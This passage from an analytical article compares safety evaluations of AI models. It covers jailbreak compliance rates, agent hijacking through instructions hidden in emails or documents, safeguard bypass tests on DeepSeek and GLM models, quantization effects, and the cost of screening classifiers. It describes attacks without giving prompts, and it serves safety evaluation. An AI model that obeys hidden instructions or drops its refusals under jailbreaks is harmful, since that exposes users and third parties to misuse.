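Quantizing models down to 4 bits barely changes how often they refuse requests, but refusals collapse at 2 bits. Mixtral refused slightly more requests at 4 bits than at 16, yet it complied with 16% of those it had refused at 16 bits. A provider that checks only the overall refusal rate would miss these changes.

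Storing context at 8 bits instead of 16 appears to carry little risk. The table doesn't cover lower-precision parameters, so it can't show that running a whole model at 8 bits is equally safe.

### Distillation or the developer's choices?

Distillation does not seem to be the main cause of weak safety, because R1, a large model that DeepSeek trained directly, was also unsafe. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 had not had extensive safety training and may have been substantially less safe than V3, DeepSeek's earlier model. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and said a separate risk-control system raised it to a superior level. Anyone who runs R1 on their own computers gets the model without that system.

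In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. DeepSeek's models complied with harmful requests in 95% to 100% of tests using publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals), compared with 5% to 12% for the American models, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow the hidden instructions.

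The American group included a small model, GPT-5-mini, and an open-weight one, gpt-oss. If the 5% to 12% range covers them too, neither small size nor open weights explains DeepSeek's result.

Later Chinese models differ a good deal from one another. In May 2026 Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, in *Security Stress Test*, got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro in 98% to 100% of their tests. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a more mixed picture for another large open-weight model:

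- None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also seemed to withstand attacks that CAISI's software refined over many attempts for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the American ones.
- It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But in ten tasks that asked an agent to develop working attacks on software, without any openly malicious wording, it never refused.
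- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models and much more often than American ones.

CAISI tested the American models with all the safeguards their developers provide to the public, including separate programs that screen requests in dangerous fields. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where only the model's own training could stop a harmful answer. The comparison fairly reflects what users get, but part of the gap comes from the screening rather than the models. CAISI also warns that people who run open-weight models themselves can remove the refusals.

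GLM-5.2's better results suggest that a developer can considerably improve the safety of an open-weight model if it chooses to. Copying another company's model can reduce safety. The campaigns Anthropic described targeted Claude's abilities, so the accused companies' models would have learned few of its refusals.

### Are small models worse?

Within the R1 family, the smaller students were generally less safe on direct requests, but not on every test. When Zhang, Zeng and colleagues used harmful prompts that real people had sent to ChatGPT, the smallest student refused 78% outright, while the 32-billion-parameter one refused 50%. Small models may refuse some requests because they are less accurate at identifying dangerous ones, which would also explain why the smallest student refused more harmless questions than the larger ones did even before its safety training.

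Safety varied much more by developer than by model size. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model by the company's standards, was safer than the 671-billion-parameter R1 on all four of Zhou and colleagues' tests, and by at least 45 points on three of them. o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the multilingual prompts that Zhang, Liu and colleagues used, a lower rate than any of the three open-weight models they tested.

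These results make it unlikely that low cost alone makes a model unsafe. They don't establish that Claude Haiku 5.5 is as safe as Opus 5.5, or GPT-6 Luna as safe as Astra. The tests compared models from different companies, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, and mostly used single requests rather than long agent tasks.

### What screening costs

Safety training is built into a model, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer. Screening adds a cost to every request, because another program has to read the request and the reply. Suppose a small model does this at $0.10 per million tokens, the input price of Haiku 5.5 and Luna. For a request with $I$ input tokens and $O$ output tokens, at prices $p_I$ and $p_O$ per million, screening raises the bill by the fraction

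$$\frac{0.10\,(I + O)}{p_I I + p_O O}.$$

The table applies this to the document summary and the 100-step agent job priced earlier, assuming that the screener reads each piece of the agent's text only once:

| Model that does the work | Added cost, summary | Added cost, agent job |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.1% | 1.3% |
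| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 4.5% |

Screening costs 0.06 cents for the summary in every row, while the work itself gets much cheaper. The screening cost is negligible on an expensive model but could take a large part of the profit on a cheap one. A provider that serves a billion free users therefore has a financial reason to leave screening off.

Providers can reduce the cost by checking in two stages. If a simpler program checks every summary at a tenth of the screener's price and passes 5% on to the screener, the added cost on Haiku falls from 43% to about 6%. This makes the model less safe unless the simpler program catches nearly everything dangerous.

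A company might also screen only the subjects where harm would be greatest, or only its most capable models. Anthropic hands questions flagged in Fable 5.2 to a weaker model. This fits the second approach, because it makes sense only if Anthropic considers the weaker model's answers less dangerous.

### The argument that weaker models do less harm

A cheap model that agrees to help with something dangerous may not be much help. Zhou and colleagues found evidence for this when they scored, from 0 to 5, how skilfully models manipulated a simulated phishing victim. R1 scored 2.89, its 70-billion-parameter student scored 1.96, and Llama 3.3, the model DeepSeek trained to make the student, scored 1.61. The student was less dangerous than R1, but distillation made it riskier than Llama 3.3 because it was both more skilled and less likely to refuse.

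GLM-5.2 was also less capable than Anthropic's models in CAISI's cyber tests. On a benchmark of building attacks on a web browser's software, it reached 21% of the goals, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the model that Anthropic restricts. For now, a less capable model that refuses nothing is a smaller threat than an unrestricted Mythos would be.

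But this protection is temporary. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same cyber abilities as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. It also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. If cheap models stay that far behind, a developer that withholds a dangerous ability gains four to eight months before an open-weight model offers something similar, with refusals that users can remove.
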